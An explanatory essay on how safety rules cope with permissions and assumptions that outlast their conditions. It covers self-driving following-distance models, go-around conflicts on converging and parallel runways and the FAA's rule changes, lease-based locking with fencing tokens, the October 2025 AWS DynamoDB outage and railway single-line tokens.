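Deciding who should choose the numbers is harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. No single set of values suits every road. A follower that allowed for braking at only 1 m/s² on ice, while the leader braked at 8 on a dry patch, would need a gap of 455 metres. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car could still pick the wrong set, for example by failing to detect ice. The choice is also partly social. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that physics alone cannot settle where assertive driving becomes aggressive, because that depends on what a particular society accepts.

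A car usually has several neighbours, and its duties to them could conflict. RSS avoids such conflicts on a single road by having each vehicle ahead set an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately gave the front car no duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because it might have to brake for a third car at the same time. These simple rules fail where roads merge or cross. The researchers describe a car that would have to follow one route to respond to one neighbour and a different route to respond to another. Their revised rules measure each car's sideways movement against its own route and take right of way into account.

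One objection to the decision about cars behind is that a blameless car can still be hit. If a car brakes hard and a tailgater 40 metres back runs into it, the tailgater is responsible, but the people in front may be the ones injured. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. A car in the middle lane with others on all sides cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, and could rule that out only by staying parked. They do require a car to avoid a crash caused by another driver's mistake if it can do so without breaking its duties to everyone else.

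The claim about blame has weaker support than the claim about collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives only an informal argument that a car following the distance rule meets the RSS principles of responsibility, because those principles have no formal definition. It argues that such informal arguments are useful for deciding liability and for explaining a car's behaviour to the public.

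### IEEE 2846

The standard closest to this debate is IEEE 2846, published in April 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated vehicles must consider in a given set of scenarios. It allows any safety model, including RSS. IEEE states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could therefore use every assumption on the list and still crash because it measured the distance to the car ahead incorrectly.

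A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, describes how to decide which assumptions apply and how to set their values. This leaves developers much of the choice that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to make. In its May status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer.

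Intel's influence on the group seems to have declined. Weast chaired it until 2022, when a Waymo employee took over as acting chair, according to IEEE (2022). By May 2026 the eight voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attended as observers. The 2026 report doesn't name any vehicle that conforms to the standard or any regulation that requires it. The group planned to consider new project proposals at an open workshop in San Diego on 30 July 2026.

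## When a landing aircraft does not land

A safe following distance protects against a vehicle ahead that stops sooner than expected, but at an airport the danger can come from an aircraft that keeps flying when it was expected to land. In a go-around, the pilot abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again, perhaps because the wind has changed or another aircraft is still on the runway. Controllers can also order one. *A Monte Carlo Simulation for Evaluating Airborne Collision Risk in Intersecting Runways* (Henry, Schmitz and colleagues) puts the rate at about one in a thousand flights. At that rate, a runway with 400 arrivals a day would have a go-around every two or three days.

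Pilots need to be free to go around until the last moment, so other aircraft near the airport can't count on a landing until it has happened.

### Runways that cross only in the air

A runway's number gives its compass direction in tens of degrees, and the letters L and R distinguish parallel runways. At Las Vegas, runway 25L points roughly west and 19R roughly south. The two runways don't touch, but the extended centreline of 25L crosses the takeoff path from 19R. An aircraft landing on 25L stops before that crossing, so it can meet an aircraft taking off from 19R only if it goes around instead of landing.

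The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had rules for two departures whose paths cross. But according to the safety magazine ISHN, those rules did not stop a controller from clearing an aircraft to land when a go-around (an aborted landing) would put it on a collision course with another aircraft. In assume-guarantee terms, each takeoff relied on the arriving aircraft landing, which no pilot had guaranteed.

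Investigators had already seen a go-around cause a near-collision at an airport where runways cross. At LaGuardia airport in New York on 3 April 1998, a controller cleared an Air Canada A319 for takeoff while a US Airways DC-9 was approaching a crossing runway. The runway rule required the A319 to pass the intersection before the DC-9 reached the start of its runway. About 30 seconds after clearing the A319, the controller realised that it wouldn't and told the DC-9 to go around. This avoided a breach of the rule but put both aircraft in the air over the intersection. The DC-9's captain estimated that he passed 85 feet (26 metres) below the A319, with 75 feet between them horizontally.

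The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2000) that the go-around instruction may have increased the risk. LaGuardia controllers learned on the job not to clear a takeoff from that runway once an arriving jet was within 2 miles of the threshold, but the tower's written procedures didn't include this. The controller thought the DC-9 was 2 to 2.5 miles out when he cleared the A319, but according to radar data it was about 1.6 miles out. The NTSB asked the FAA to set a distance greater than 2 miles at LaGuardia and to study whether other airports needed a formal distance.

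The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a conflict at John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) in July 2008 between aircraft using two runways that do not intersect but whose flight paths can cross. A Cayman Airways 737 went around because it was too high, just as a LAN 767 took off from the other runway. The controller began to give the 737 a right turn, broke off, told it to stay at 1,000 feet and then ordered a quick left turn. The two aircraft came within 0.57 nautical miles (1.06 kilometres) horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The 737 then flew at 1,000 feet through an area where the minimum altitude for clearing terrain and obstacles was 1,400 feet. The controller had taken the 1,000 feet from the tower's written go-around procedure, so the fallback procedure itself was unsafe.

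Six days later, while investigators were still working on the case, another go-around on the same pair of runways brought two aircraft within 0.44 nautical miles and 800 feet of each other. An FAA regional director then halted converging operations at JFK until the tower had a plan that complied with the rules.

The NTSB blamed the JFK tower for breaking existing separation rules, and one controller for clearing the takeoff without allowing for a go-around. The relevant rule prohibited an arriving aircraft from crossing the other aircraft's flight path too early, even when their runways didn't intersect. But the tower's manager said controllers ran the two runways independently whenever they could keep the aircraft apart by sight. The disagreement seems to be about whether an aircraft that is about to land has a flight path beyond its runway, which it does only if it goes around.

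### Five incidents and a recommendation

On 1 July 2013 the NTSB issued recommendation A-13-024. It asked the FAA to change its procedures so that an aircraft going around would not be on a potential collision course with another aircraft that was landing or taking off. ISHN lists the five incidents behind it:

| Date | Airport | Aircraft going around | Other aircraft | Closest distance, horizontal and vertical |
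|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2006 | Las Vegas | United A320 | American 757, taking off | 1,400 ft, 300 ft |
| 26 April 2012 | Las Vegas | JetBlue A320 | Learjet 60, taking off | 1,800 ft, 100 ft |
| 14 July 2012 | Charlotte | ExpressJet Embraer 145 | Air Wisconsin regional jet, taking off | 1,000 ft, 400 ft |
| 30 July 2012 | Las Vegas | Spirit A319 | Cessna Citation, landing | 1,300 ft, 100 ft |
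| 30 July 2012 | New York JFK | American 737 | Pinnacle regional jet, taking off | 1,800 ft, 300 ft |

The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports a collision hazard. None of the five pairs came within 500 feet. The Charlotte pair came closest, at a straight-line distance of about 1,080 feet, which an aircraft flying at 140 knots covers in less than five seconds.

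Different tower controllers were handling the two aircraft in each case, according to Flying's *Near Misses Prompt NTSB Recommendations*. A controller who heard about a go-around therefore could not warn the other crew directly. At least one pilot in each case quickly changed course, according to AP's *Changes urged after 5 near airline collisions* (2013). In the JetBlue case both did, with the A320 turning left and the Learjet climbing rapidly (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 at Las Vegas on Apr 26th 2012, near collision*). Pilots were thus making up for a gap in the rules while close to the ground and with a few seconds to act.

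### Las Vegas, 4 July 2013

Three days after the NTSB issued its recommendation, it happened again at Las Vegas. According to the NTSB's account, reproduced in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary OPS13IA071*, one tower controller was handling landings on runway 25L and another takeoffs from 19R.

At 5:08:14 pm, a radar controller cleared a Southwest 737 for its approach to runway 25L and told the pilot to contact the tower. The pilot didn't call for more than three and a half minutes. At 5:10:59, the takeoff controller cleared a Gulfstream business jet to depart from runway 19R. At 5:11:53, the 737's pilot called the tower. He was already over the runway and was going around because of a 20-knot tailwind. The landing controller immediately told him that another aircraft was just lifting off from 19R.

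Thirteen seconds after the 737's call, the takeoff controller warned the Gulfstream's pilot about the 737 and told him to "stay low". The landing controller told the 737 to fly straight ahead and climb to 7,000 feet. Each pilot reported seeing the other aircraft, and the controllers told both to keep clear by sight. At 5:12:17 the takeoff controller repeated that the 737 was climbing and that the Gulfstream should stay low.

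Fifteen seconds later the Gulfstream's pilot reported that he was climbing. His onboard collision avoidance system had issued a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The controller replied that the 737 was "well behind and lower than you". If so, staying low would have kept the Gulfstream closer in height to the 737, which was climbing towards it. The controllers had planned for the 737 to pass above the Gulfstream, but the Gulfstream got higher first. The two aircraft came within about 0.21 nautical miles (1,280 feet) horizontally and 400 to 500 feet vertically.

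The 737's pilot later telephoned the tower supervisor. He was concerned that the landing controller had shown little urgency, and he said the instructions should have been clearer.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the FAA's inadequate procedures, which did not require a specific separation between aircraft on such runways. It also cited the FAA's failure to correct a known deficiency that had already caused repeated conflicts. It did not include the pilot's late call or either controller in the probable cause. That omission seems right, because an earlier call would not have changed the tailwind, and the takeoff controller would still have been free to release the Gulfstream. The NTSB had reached a similar view of the JetBlue case. According to the text reproduced on accidents.app, it found that the FAA neither prohibited the simultaneous operation nor set a minimum separation if a pilot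 went around.

This conclusion differs from the one on JFK in 2008, although the geometry was much the same. Blaming the tower implies that the rule is adequate and that controllers need to follow it. By 2013, conflicts at three airports had made it harder to believe that the rule was adequate.

### The repair of January 2014

The FAA had also found the problem independently. At some airports, aircraft on converging runways were passing through the crossing point within 14 seconds of each other, or about half a nautical mile at 140 knots. The FAA's *Converging Runway Operations* (2014) added paragraph 3-9-9 to the controllers' rulebook. Under this rule, a takeoff may not begin until the preceding aircraft on the other runway is out of the way. A landing aircraft is out of the way once it has finished its landing roll and will stop short of the projected crossing point, has passed that point,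 or has crossed over the departure runway.

The paragraph also requires controllers to check whether the extended centreline of one runway crosses the other runway, or the other's extended centreline, within 1 nautical mile of either departure end. If it does, they must treat the two runways as if they crossed on the ground.

Because the takeoff waits until the landing is over, the controller doesn't have to predict that the first aircraft will land. Under the older rule from the JFK case, the next arrival may not reach its threshold until the departure has passed the crossing point or is turning away. If the departure has passed, an arrival that goes around at the threshold will cross behind it. But before releasing the takeoff, the controller still has to predict that the departure will pass the crossing point in time, and at LaGuardia that prediction was wrong.

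The change took effect in three stages. Seven airports, including Las Vegas, Charlotte and JFK, had to comply from 15 January 2014, and ten more from 2 April. All other affected airports followed on 9 July.

A companion notice, also called *Converging Runway Operations* (2014), allowed tower managers to develop local procedures for these runways. The procedures had to ensure that an arrival going around would not conflict with a departure. FAA headquarters had to approve the procedures, and managers had to evaluate them every year. Managers could choose from several aids, including an Arrival Departure Window, a virtual intersection point shown on the airport's ground radar, and cutoff points.

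The FAA's *Non-Intersecting Converging Runway Operations* (June 2015) added an exception to the 1-mile test, so controllers no longer had to treat the runways as crossing if their facility's written directive specified such an aid. The FAA said it had found, while developing the window, that some layouts could safely operate independently without a window. This explains why the blanket rule was too strict for some airports, but it doesn't show that every listed aid is as safe as the rule it replaces. The paragraph later changed in other ways, such as longer waits behind the largest aircraft, but a later copy, *Nonintersecting Converging Runway Operations*, keeps both the 1-mile test and the exception.

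### The Arrival Departure Window

An Arrival Departure Window is a stretch of the approach path. While any arriving aircraft is inside it, the controller holds takeoffs on the converging runway in case the aircraft goes around. The controller therefore doesn't have to predict whether it will.

This example of the window uses invented numbers. A departing aircraft takes 45 seconds, give or take 8, from the start of its takeoff roll to the crossing point. The airport's minimum gap between two aircraft at that point is 14 seconds. Arrivals fly at 140 knots, and we assume for simplicity that they keep that speed if they go around.

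- An arrival that goes around should get there at least 14 seconds before the earliest departure, so it must be no more than 45 − 8 − 14 = 23 seconds away when the takeoff begins. At 140 knots, that is 0.9 nautical miles.
- Otherwise it should get there at least 14 seconds after the latest departure, so it must be at least 45 + 8 + 14 = 67 seconds away, or 2.6 nautical miles.

The controller therefore holds takeoffs while an arrival is between 0.9 and 2.6 nautical miles from the crossing point. A takeoff can start when an arrival is closer than 0.9 nautical miles because the arrival would be well past the crossing point before the departure got there. The window lasts 44 seconds. If the uncertainty doubled to 16 seconds, it would last 60.

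A real window has to account for different aircraft, winds and pilots. Henry and colleagues at the non-profit MITRE Corporation developed a way to calculate this window with a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by running a random process many times.

The simulation is based on radar records of hundreds of thousands of flights. These records contained too few go-arounds, so a statistical model generates new flights that resemble the recorded ones. Each flight consists of a speed and an altitude for every second. Since these values change smoothly, about 30 numbers capture 99.5% of the variation between flights. The model draws those numbers at random and adjusts them for wind, temperature, the runway and the point where the go-around begins.

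Each simulation run pairs one departure with one go-around in the same weather. It picks a random position for the arriving aircraft at the moment the departing aircraft begins its takeoff, then calculates how close the two get. A distance of less than 500 feet counts as a conflict. Neither crew reacts to the other, and no controller steps in. The researchers argue that this assumption isn't overly pessimistic, because there may be no time to react after a late go-around.

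Henry and colleagues also had to choose how much risk to accept. FAA guidance allowed a near midair collision at most once in ten million operations, but had no specific figure for airspace near the ground. An aircraft at low altitude can't safely descend to avoid another, so they used the stricter limit for collisions, one in a billion.

Their case study used an imaginary airport with two 7,000-foot runways at right angles. In 1,000,000 runs they found 1,017 conflicts. Every run contained a go-around, which they assumed happens once in a thousand arrivals, so the risk per arrival without a window is:

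0.001 × (1,017 / 1,000,000) ≈ 1.02 in a million

On a runway with 500 arrivals a day, each paired with a takeoff as in the simulation, that would mean a conflict about every five years. This risk is still about a thousand times the chosen limit, so the window has to cover all but about one in a thousand conflicts. Henry and colleagues fitted a curve to the arrivals' positions in the 1,017 conflicts and cut off half of that one-in-a-thousand allowance at each end. The resulting window ran from 1.56 nautical miles before the landing threshold to 0.28 past it. At 140 knots, an aircraft would take about 47 seconds to fly through the window.

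The ends of this window are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. One in a thousand of 1,017 conflicts is about one conflict, or half a conflict at each end, so the exact edges depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve where there are almost no data to check it. A standard test found no mismatch between the curve and the data, but such a test is not very informative about the extremes. The number of conflicts the window lets through also depends on the assumed go-around rate, and would be ten times as high if gusty weather made go-arounds ten times as common.

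A window also depends on the departing aircraft starting to roll promptly. Suppose the controller in the invented example releases a takeoff when the next arrival is 3 nautical miles, or 77 seconds, from the crossing point. The departing aircraft should reach that point about 32 seconds before the arrival. If its crew take 20 seconds to start rolling, the lead shrinks to 12 seconds, and in the worst case to 4. A LaGuardia controller blamed a slow takeoff for another close call in January 1998. *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026) reported that an erroneous warning light slowed a takeoff at Boston in June 2026.

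### What waiting costs

Treating two runways as if they crossed can reduce how many arrivals, takeoffs or both an airport can handle. Suppose a landing aircraft in the invented example takes 50 seconds from the threshold to the end of its landing roll. A takeoff can start only after that, and it needs up to 53 seconds to reach the crossing point, which it must do before the next arrival reaches its threshold. Arrivals must therefore be at least 103 seconds apart to fit one takeoff between each pair, which limits the airport to about 35 arrivals an hour.

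With the window, arrivals could come every 90 seconds, or 40 an hour. The window would block takeoffs for 44 of those seconds, and a takeoff could begin in the other 46. Here the window recovers five arrivals an hour, but the result depends heavily on the layout. An airport that could safely run its two runways independently would lose capacity under either rule. Busy airports therefore have a reason to calculate their own windows, and the FAA has a reason to check those calculations carefully.

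### Parallel runways and a turn after the go-around

The 1-mile test is based on where the runways point, so it does not cover parallel runways, whose extended centrelines never meet. But aircraft turn after takeoff and after a go-around, and two conflicts in 2026 involved parallel runways.

At Nashville on 18 April 2026, Southwest flight 1152 took off from runway 02R while Southwest flight 507 was approaching the parallel runway, 02L. Flight 507 went around because of gusty wind. According to AeroInside's *Southwest B38M and B738 at Nashville on Apr 18th 2026* (2026), the tower told it to climb to 2,000 feet and then to turn right to a heading of 110 degrees. Runway 02L points about 20 degrees east of north, so this was a right-angle turn across the path of aircraft departing from 02R.

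The controller next told flight 507 to climb to 3,000 feet and asked flight 1152 to stop at 2,000. Flight 1152 was already higher, so the controller told flight 507 to stay at 2,000 instead. Both crews received resolution advisories, and one aircraft climbed while the other descended. Position data from the aircraft showed them about 400 feet apart vertically and less than 0.08 nautical miles (490 feet) apart horizontally.

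The FAA opened an investigation. Its early statement, quoted in WTOP News' *Two Southwest Airlines planes came dangerously close in Nashville* (2026), attributed the conflict to air traffic control instructions that put flight 507 in the other aircraft's path. The runway layout created the crossing point at Las Vegas, but at Nashville the controller's instruction to turn created it after the takeoff had begun. A window calculated from the runway centrelines would therefore not have delayed that takeoff.

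The conflict at Atlanta happened on 27 July 2026. Delta flight 1568 was about to land when its pilot asked whether anyone was on the runway. The tower replied that an aircraft was just leaving it, but the pilot decided to go around. Cooper (2026) reported in *Anti-collision alarms sound in the cockpits of two Delta planes* that Delta flight 2472 had just taken off from a parallel runway. The controller told both aircraft to turn right and climb to 4,000 feet.

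Resolution advisories sounded in both cockpits almost immediately. The controller then asked flight 2472 whether it could turn left, according to the recording transcribed in WSB-TV's *2 Delta planes nearly collide at Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta International Airport* (2026). After its crew replied, the controller told flight 1568 to turn left and flight 2472 to turn right. Cooper gave the closest distance as about 1,800 feet horizontally and 600 vertically, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) gave 1,230 and 550. Both cited the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, so these figures are best treated as estimates until the FAA publishes its own.

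The FAA said that flight 1568 went around because another aircraft was slow to leave the runway, according to The Washington Times (2026). The go-around then led to a conflict with an aircraft on a different runway, and none of the three crews had to act recklessly for this to happen.

The paragraph on crossing runways in the FAA's 2014 rulebook also covers parallel runways at least 2,500 feet apart if the projected flight paths will cross, but only for wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind a large aircraft. Extending the go-around rules in the same way would mean checking where controllers are likely to send each aircraft, as well as where the runways point.

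Towers could assign headings and altitudes in advance so that an aircraft going around and a departure from the next runway never get the same airspace by default. This would disrupt traffic less than holding every takeoff on a parallel runway until the neighbouring arrival had landed, which would remove much of the benefit of having two runways. Towers with converging runways already have to plan for this if they use a local procedure. The plan also needs checking against terrain and obstacles, since the altitude in JFK's written procedure was 400 feet too low for the area where the controller sent the 737.

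## Permissions that outlast the conditions they were given for

On 20 June 2026, an airliner at Boston's Logan airport started its takeoff on an out-of-date clearance, and a second airliner's go-around kept the two apart. Delta flight 2351 was approaching runway 33L, which crosses runway 27, where American flight 3161 was waiting to depart. One controller handled both runways. The times below come from the NTSB's preliminary report, which the research site NTSB Reports reproduces.

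| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:32:35 | The controller clears the Delta A319 to land on 33L and mentions an aircraft holding on 27 |
| 11:33:33 | A small turboprop crosses the start of 33L and lands ahead of the A319 |
| 11:33:43 | The controller clears the American 737 to take off from 27 |
| 11:34:06 | The 737 begins to roll, but is stationary again 8 seconds later |
| 11:34:37 | The 737 begins to roll again |
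| 11:34:45 | The Delta crew start to tell the tower that they are going around |
| 11:34:50 | The controller asks the American crew where they are going |

The 737's crew stopped because of a warning that the aircraft was not set up correctly for takeoff. They checked the flaps, trim, parking brake and speedbrake, decided that the warning was probably false, and set off again 54 seconds after the clearance. The controller heard nothing from them in between. Delta's captain had heard the takeoff clearance and expected the 737 to be gone before he arrived. But he had seen it roll and stop, so he watched it, and when it came down the runway he told his first officer to go around. The NTSB's preliminary estimate is that the aircraft came within about 670 feet (204 metres) of each other. An earlier estimate from public flight-tracking data, reported in the Associated Press' *Jets were 300 feet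 apart in Boston close call* (2026), was roughly 300 feet.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which Cooper says usually takes one to two years. On the evidence so far, the clearance was probably right when the controller gave it. If the 737 had kept rolling at 11:34:06, it would have been 39 seconds into its takeoff when the Delta crew called, and probably past the crossing point. But the clearance did not expire, so the crew could still use it after the gap in traffic had closed.

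This assessment could change depending on which runway the turboprop left. The report's timeline has it leaving runway 27 at 11:34:33, but the controller remembered it leaving 33L. If it was on 27, the 737 did not have a clear runway on its first attempt either.

### The paper strip and the red lights

Boston's controllers keep a paper strip for each flight, and this controller said he normally tilted the strip after clearing the flight for takeoff. He thought he saw the 737 start its roll, assumed it would continue, and turned his attention to the turboprop, which had to leave the runway before the A319 landed. When the tower's ground radar alarm sounded, he saw that the 737's strip was not tilted and concluded that he must not have cleared it. He therefore asked the crew whether he had cleared them, and they replied that he had.

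By then the Delta crew were already climbing away, so the strip misled the controller only about whose mistake it was. Earlier, at 11:34:30, the 737 was standing on the runway with a clearance it could use at any moment, but the strips would have suggested that it had none. Giving the clearance and tilting the strip were separate actions, so he could do one without the other. Software that grants locks can avoid this problem by recording each lock in the same operation that grants it.

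Runway 27 also has takeoff hold lights, which turn red when an automatic system predicts a conflict. According to the FAA's preliminary analysis of the system's data, the lights were red while the 737 was lining up and the turboprop was approaching. They went out when the turboprop was about to cross runway 27, and came on again when the A319 was on final approach. Both American pilots said they did not see the lights.

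The pilots could have missed the later warning if it came on after the 737 had rolled past the lights, but that would not explain why they didn't see the earlier one. Either they overlooked or forgot it, or the data do not match what the lights did. The cockpit voice recordings might have helped, but later audio had overwritten them before investigators asked for them.

### Taking a permission back

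A controller who notices a conflict in time can cancel a clearance. At JFK in January 2023, an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway without permission while a Delta 737 was accelerating along it. The controller cancelled the 737's takeoff clearance five seconds after the ground-radar alarm, and the 737 braked from a top speed of 121 mph, according to the NTSB.

The NTSB described another cancelled takeoff at Washington National on 29 May 2024, also on crossing runways. At 14:21:13 the controller cancelled one aircraft's takeoff clearance and told the other, which was landing, to go around. Six seconds later the departing crew reported that they were stopping. Ten seconds after that, the landing crew replied that they couldn't go around because they had already landed. The go-around instruction alone would not have helped.

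A permission can be cancelled only if someone knows it is still in effect and the message reaches the holder while the holder can still stop. At Boston, the controller did not know the permission was still in effect. In software, if the holder of a lock has crashed or lost its connection, a message telling it to release the lock may never arrive.

### Permissions that expire

A lease doesn't need that message because it ends at a time both sides know in advance. Gray and Cheriton proposed leases in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In their example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program and receives a 10-second lease on it. If it needs the program again 5 seconds later, it can use its own copy without asking the server. After 10 seconds, it has to check with the server first.

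While the lease lasts, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. A crashed workstation can't approve anything, so anyone who wants to change the file has to wait for the lease to run out, which takes at most 10 seconds. With an ordinary lock, a holder that crashes, or a coding agent that finishes its work without releasing the lock, can block everyone else indefinitely.

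The workstation has to stop a little before the server does. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long it can safely rely on a lease as follows, counting a negative result as zero:

usable time = *T* − (*p* + 2*h*) − *e*

Here *T* is the length of the lease at the server, *p* is the message's travel time, *h* is the time each computer takes to handle it, and *e* is an allowance for disagreement between their clocks. With invented values of 10 seconds for *T*, 0.1 for *p*, 0.05 for *h* and 0.3 for *e*, the workstation can use the lease for 9.5 seconds. If *T* were only 0.4 seconds, the usable time would be zero. Such a lease is worse than none, because it makes writers wait without letting anyone read from a local copy.

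Clock errors are dangerous only when they let the workstation keep using the file after the lease has expired on the server. Suppose the workstation's clock runs 10% slow. It then takes about 10.6 real seconds to count 9.5, and since the lease took 0.2 seconds to arrive, the workstation keeps using the file until about 10.8 seconds after the server granted the lease. For the last 0.8 seconds, the server may already have let someone else change the file. A fast server clock causes the same overlap. If the workstation's clock is fast or the server's is slow, the workstation gives up the lease early and has to renew it more often.

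Gray and Cheriton consider clock failures much rarer than crashes or lost messages. They say leases don't require clocks to show the same time, as long as there is a known limit on how fast the clocks can drift apart. In that case, the server can send the length of the lease instead of its end time.

A short lease means less waiting after a crash but more renewals. If a computer reads files *R* times a second, renewing a lease that is usable for *t* seconds takes 1 / (1 + *Rt*) times as many messages as checking before every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on a workstation that was recompiling a program. At that rate, a 10-second lease removes about 90% of the checks. Those checks had made up 30% of the server's traffic, so the total fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of the traffic with a lease that never expires. They had data from only one workstation and used their formula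 to estimate the effect of several workstations sharing a file.

A US clearance to leave an airport without a control tower can similarly include a void time, after which the pilot may no longer use it. At Boston, the crew would have met a requirement to start rolling within 30 seconds, since the 737 first rolled after 23. To cover a takeoff that starts and stops, the clearance would also have to lapse whenever the aircraft stopped, or set a deadline for passing the crossing point.

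### When the holder doesn't know that time is up

A lease also depends on its holder noticing when it ends. A program can be paused without knowing it, for example while the system it runs on reclaims unused memory. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, notes that such pauses are usually short but have sometimes lasted minutes, and that the database HBase used to have a fault of this kind. If the lease expires during the pause, the program may resume and write to a file that now belongs to another holder.

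Kleppmann explains that checking the lease again just before writing isn't enough, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Even if the program never pauses and sends its write in time, the network can deliver it after the lease has expired. He cites an incident at the software host GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

His solution is to have the storage system refuse late writes. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it also issues a fencing token, a number higher than any it has issued before. Every write must include the token. His example goes like this:

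1. Client 1 obtains the lease with token 33, then pauses before it writes.
2. The lease expires, and client 2 obtains a new one with token 34.
3. Client 2 writes to the file and includes token 34. The storage server accepts the write and remembers the number.
4. Client 1 resumes, still acting as if it held the lease, and sends its write with token 33.
5. The storage server has already processed a write with token 34, so it refuses this one.

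Client 1's late write may arrive after client 2 has read the file but before client 2 has written to it. If only writes include tokens, the highest token the server has received is 33, so it accepts the late write. Client 2 then overwrites it with changes based on the older version, and client 1's update is lost. Kleppmann recommends enforcing tokens on all access to the resource. The server would then have received token 34 with client 2's read and would reject client 1's late write.

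This method needs a counter that never goes backwards, but it doesn't rely on accurate clocks. A counter on one server is lost if that server fails, and counters on several servers can get out of step. Kleppmann thinks generating the numbers reliably probably requires a consensus algorithm. Some products provide this. Hazelcast, for example, documents a lock that issues a fencing token to each new holder, but the external service the lock protects must still refuse requests with older tokens.

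Kleppmann's article criticizes Redlock, a locking algorithm built on the data store Redis. A client holds the lock if it has obtained it on a majority of the servers, typically five in total. He describes a case where client 1 obtains the lock on servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so C releases the lock early, and client 2 obtains it on C, D and E. Both clients now have a majority. He argues that a well-designed algorithm should depend on clocks only for liveness, so that bad timing may delay the work but can never let two clients hold the lock at once.

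Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), published a reply the next day. He had wanted to improve on a lock that uses a single Redis server, with or without a backup that takes over if it fails. Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in the reply but did not change his conclusions. Part of the disagreement is about what the lock is for. Kleppmann recommends a single server and considers five servers excessive if a failed lock only means that a customer gets the same email twice, but he wants fencing tokens if it could mean that a patient gets the wrong dose of a drug.

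### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check can also cause trouble when every lock works. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The fault was in the system that automatically updated its entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as amazon.com into the numeric addresses computers connect to.

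AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of this automation. A Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors apply the latest plan to each of the service's names, running in separate locations so that one can carry on if another fails. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

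Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later explained the failure in a talk, of which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript. Before changing a name's entries, an Enactor has to get the lock for that name. One Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, waited longer after each failure and fell behind. Howard used invented plan numbers, which make the sequence easier to follow:

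1. The delayed Enactor has checked that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use. At that point it is.
2. While it waits for locks, the Planner produces many more plans, and a second Enactor applies plan 145 to all the names.
3. The delayed Enactor finally gets the lock for the region's main name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
4. The second Enactor, having finished, starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145. It deletes plan 110, which is now in use.

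This removed every address for the main name at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The Enactors could not repair the damage. According to Howard, each update also had to save a link to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could restore it, and the program couldn't handle a deleted plan. Engineers identified the source at 12:38 am and restored the entries by hand by 2:25. Customers could connect again between then and 2:40, as old answers stored on other computers expired.

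The delayed Enactor held a valid lock when it wrote, unlike Kleppmann's paused client. AWS's lock is an entry in the DNS itself, containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Every batch of changes begins by deleting the lock entry and creating it again, and the whole batch fails if the entry doesn't exactly match the Enactor's record of it. This closes the gap Kleppmann warns about, because nothing can happen between the check and the write. But the Enactor rechecked only its lock at that moment, and its information about the plan was out of date.

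A condition in the same batch, such as "apply this plan only if its number is higher than the current one", would have stopped plan 110. It would also make it harder to go back to an old plan on purpose, which AWS wanted operators to be able to do. Operators could still do so by reissuing the old plan's contents under a new number, so that the number records when someone authorised the plan, whatever its contents. The clean-up treated old plans as unused, but it should have confirmed that no name still pointed to a plan before deleting it.

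AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans before turning them back on. Howard said the team had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October. The team also found that the original design had been correct but the code had gradually drifted from it.

The same outage showed how expiry can disrupt a service. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual computers, uses leases to keep track of the physical servers they run on. A management system renews each lease by checking the server every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. As the leases ran out overnight, running virtual computers kept going, but EC2 could not start new ones on any server without a lease.

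When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the management system tried to set up new leases with so many servers at once that attempts timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, and the system stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and from 4:14 they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28. AWS said it would test this recovery process at scale and improve how EC2's data systems limit incoming work when queues grow.

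### Tokens and interlocking on railways

On a single-track railway, two trains travelling towards each other can't pass between stations. A simple rule is that a driver may enter a section of track only while carrying its token, a unique labelled object made of metal or wood. If a train stalls halfway, its driver still has the token, so no other train may enter. The token doesn't need to expire, since the section stays reserved for as long as the train might be in it.

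A single token is inconvenient when two trains in a row go the same way, because someone has to bring it back before the second train can leave. Edward Tyer patented an electrical solution in 1878, four years after a head-on collision at Thorpe in Norfolk. Each end of the section has a cabinet holding several tokens, and an electrical link between the cabinets allows only one token to be out at a time. Once a driver has put that token into the cabinet at the far end, either station can release another.

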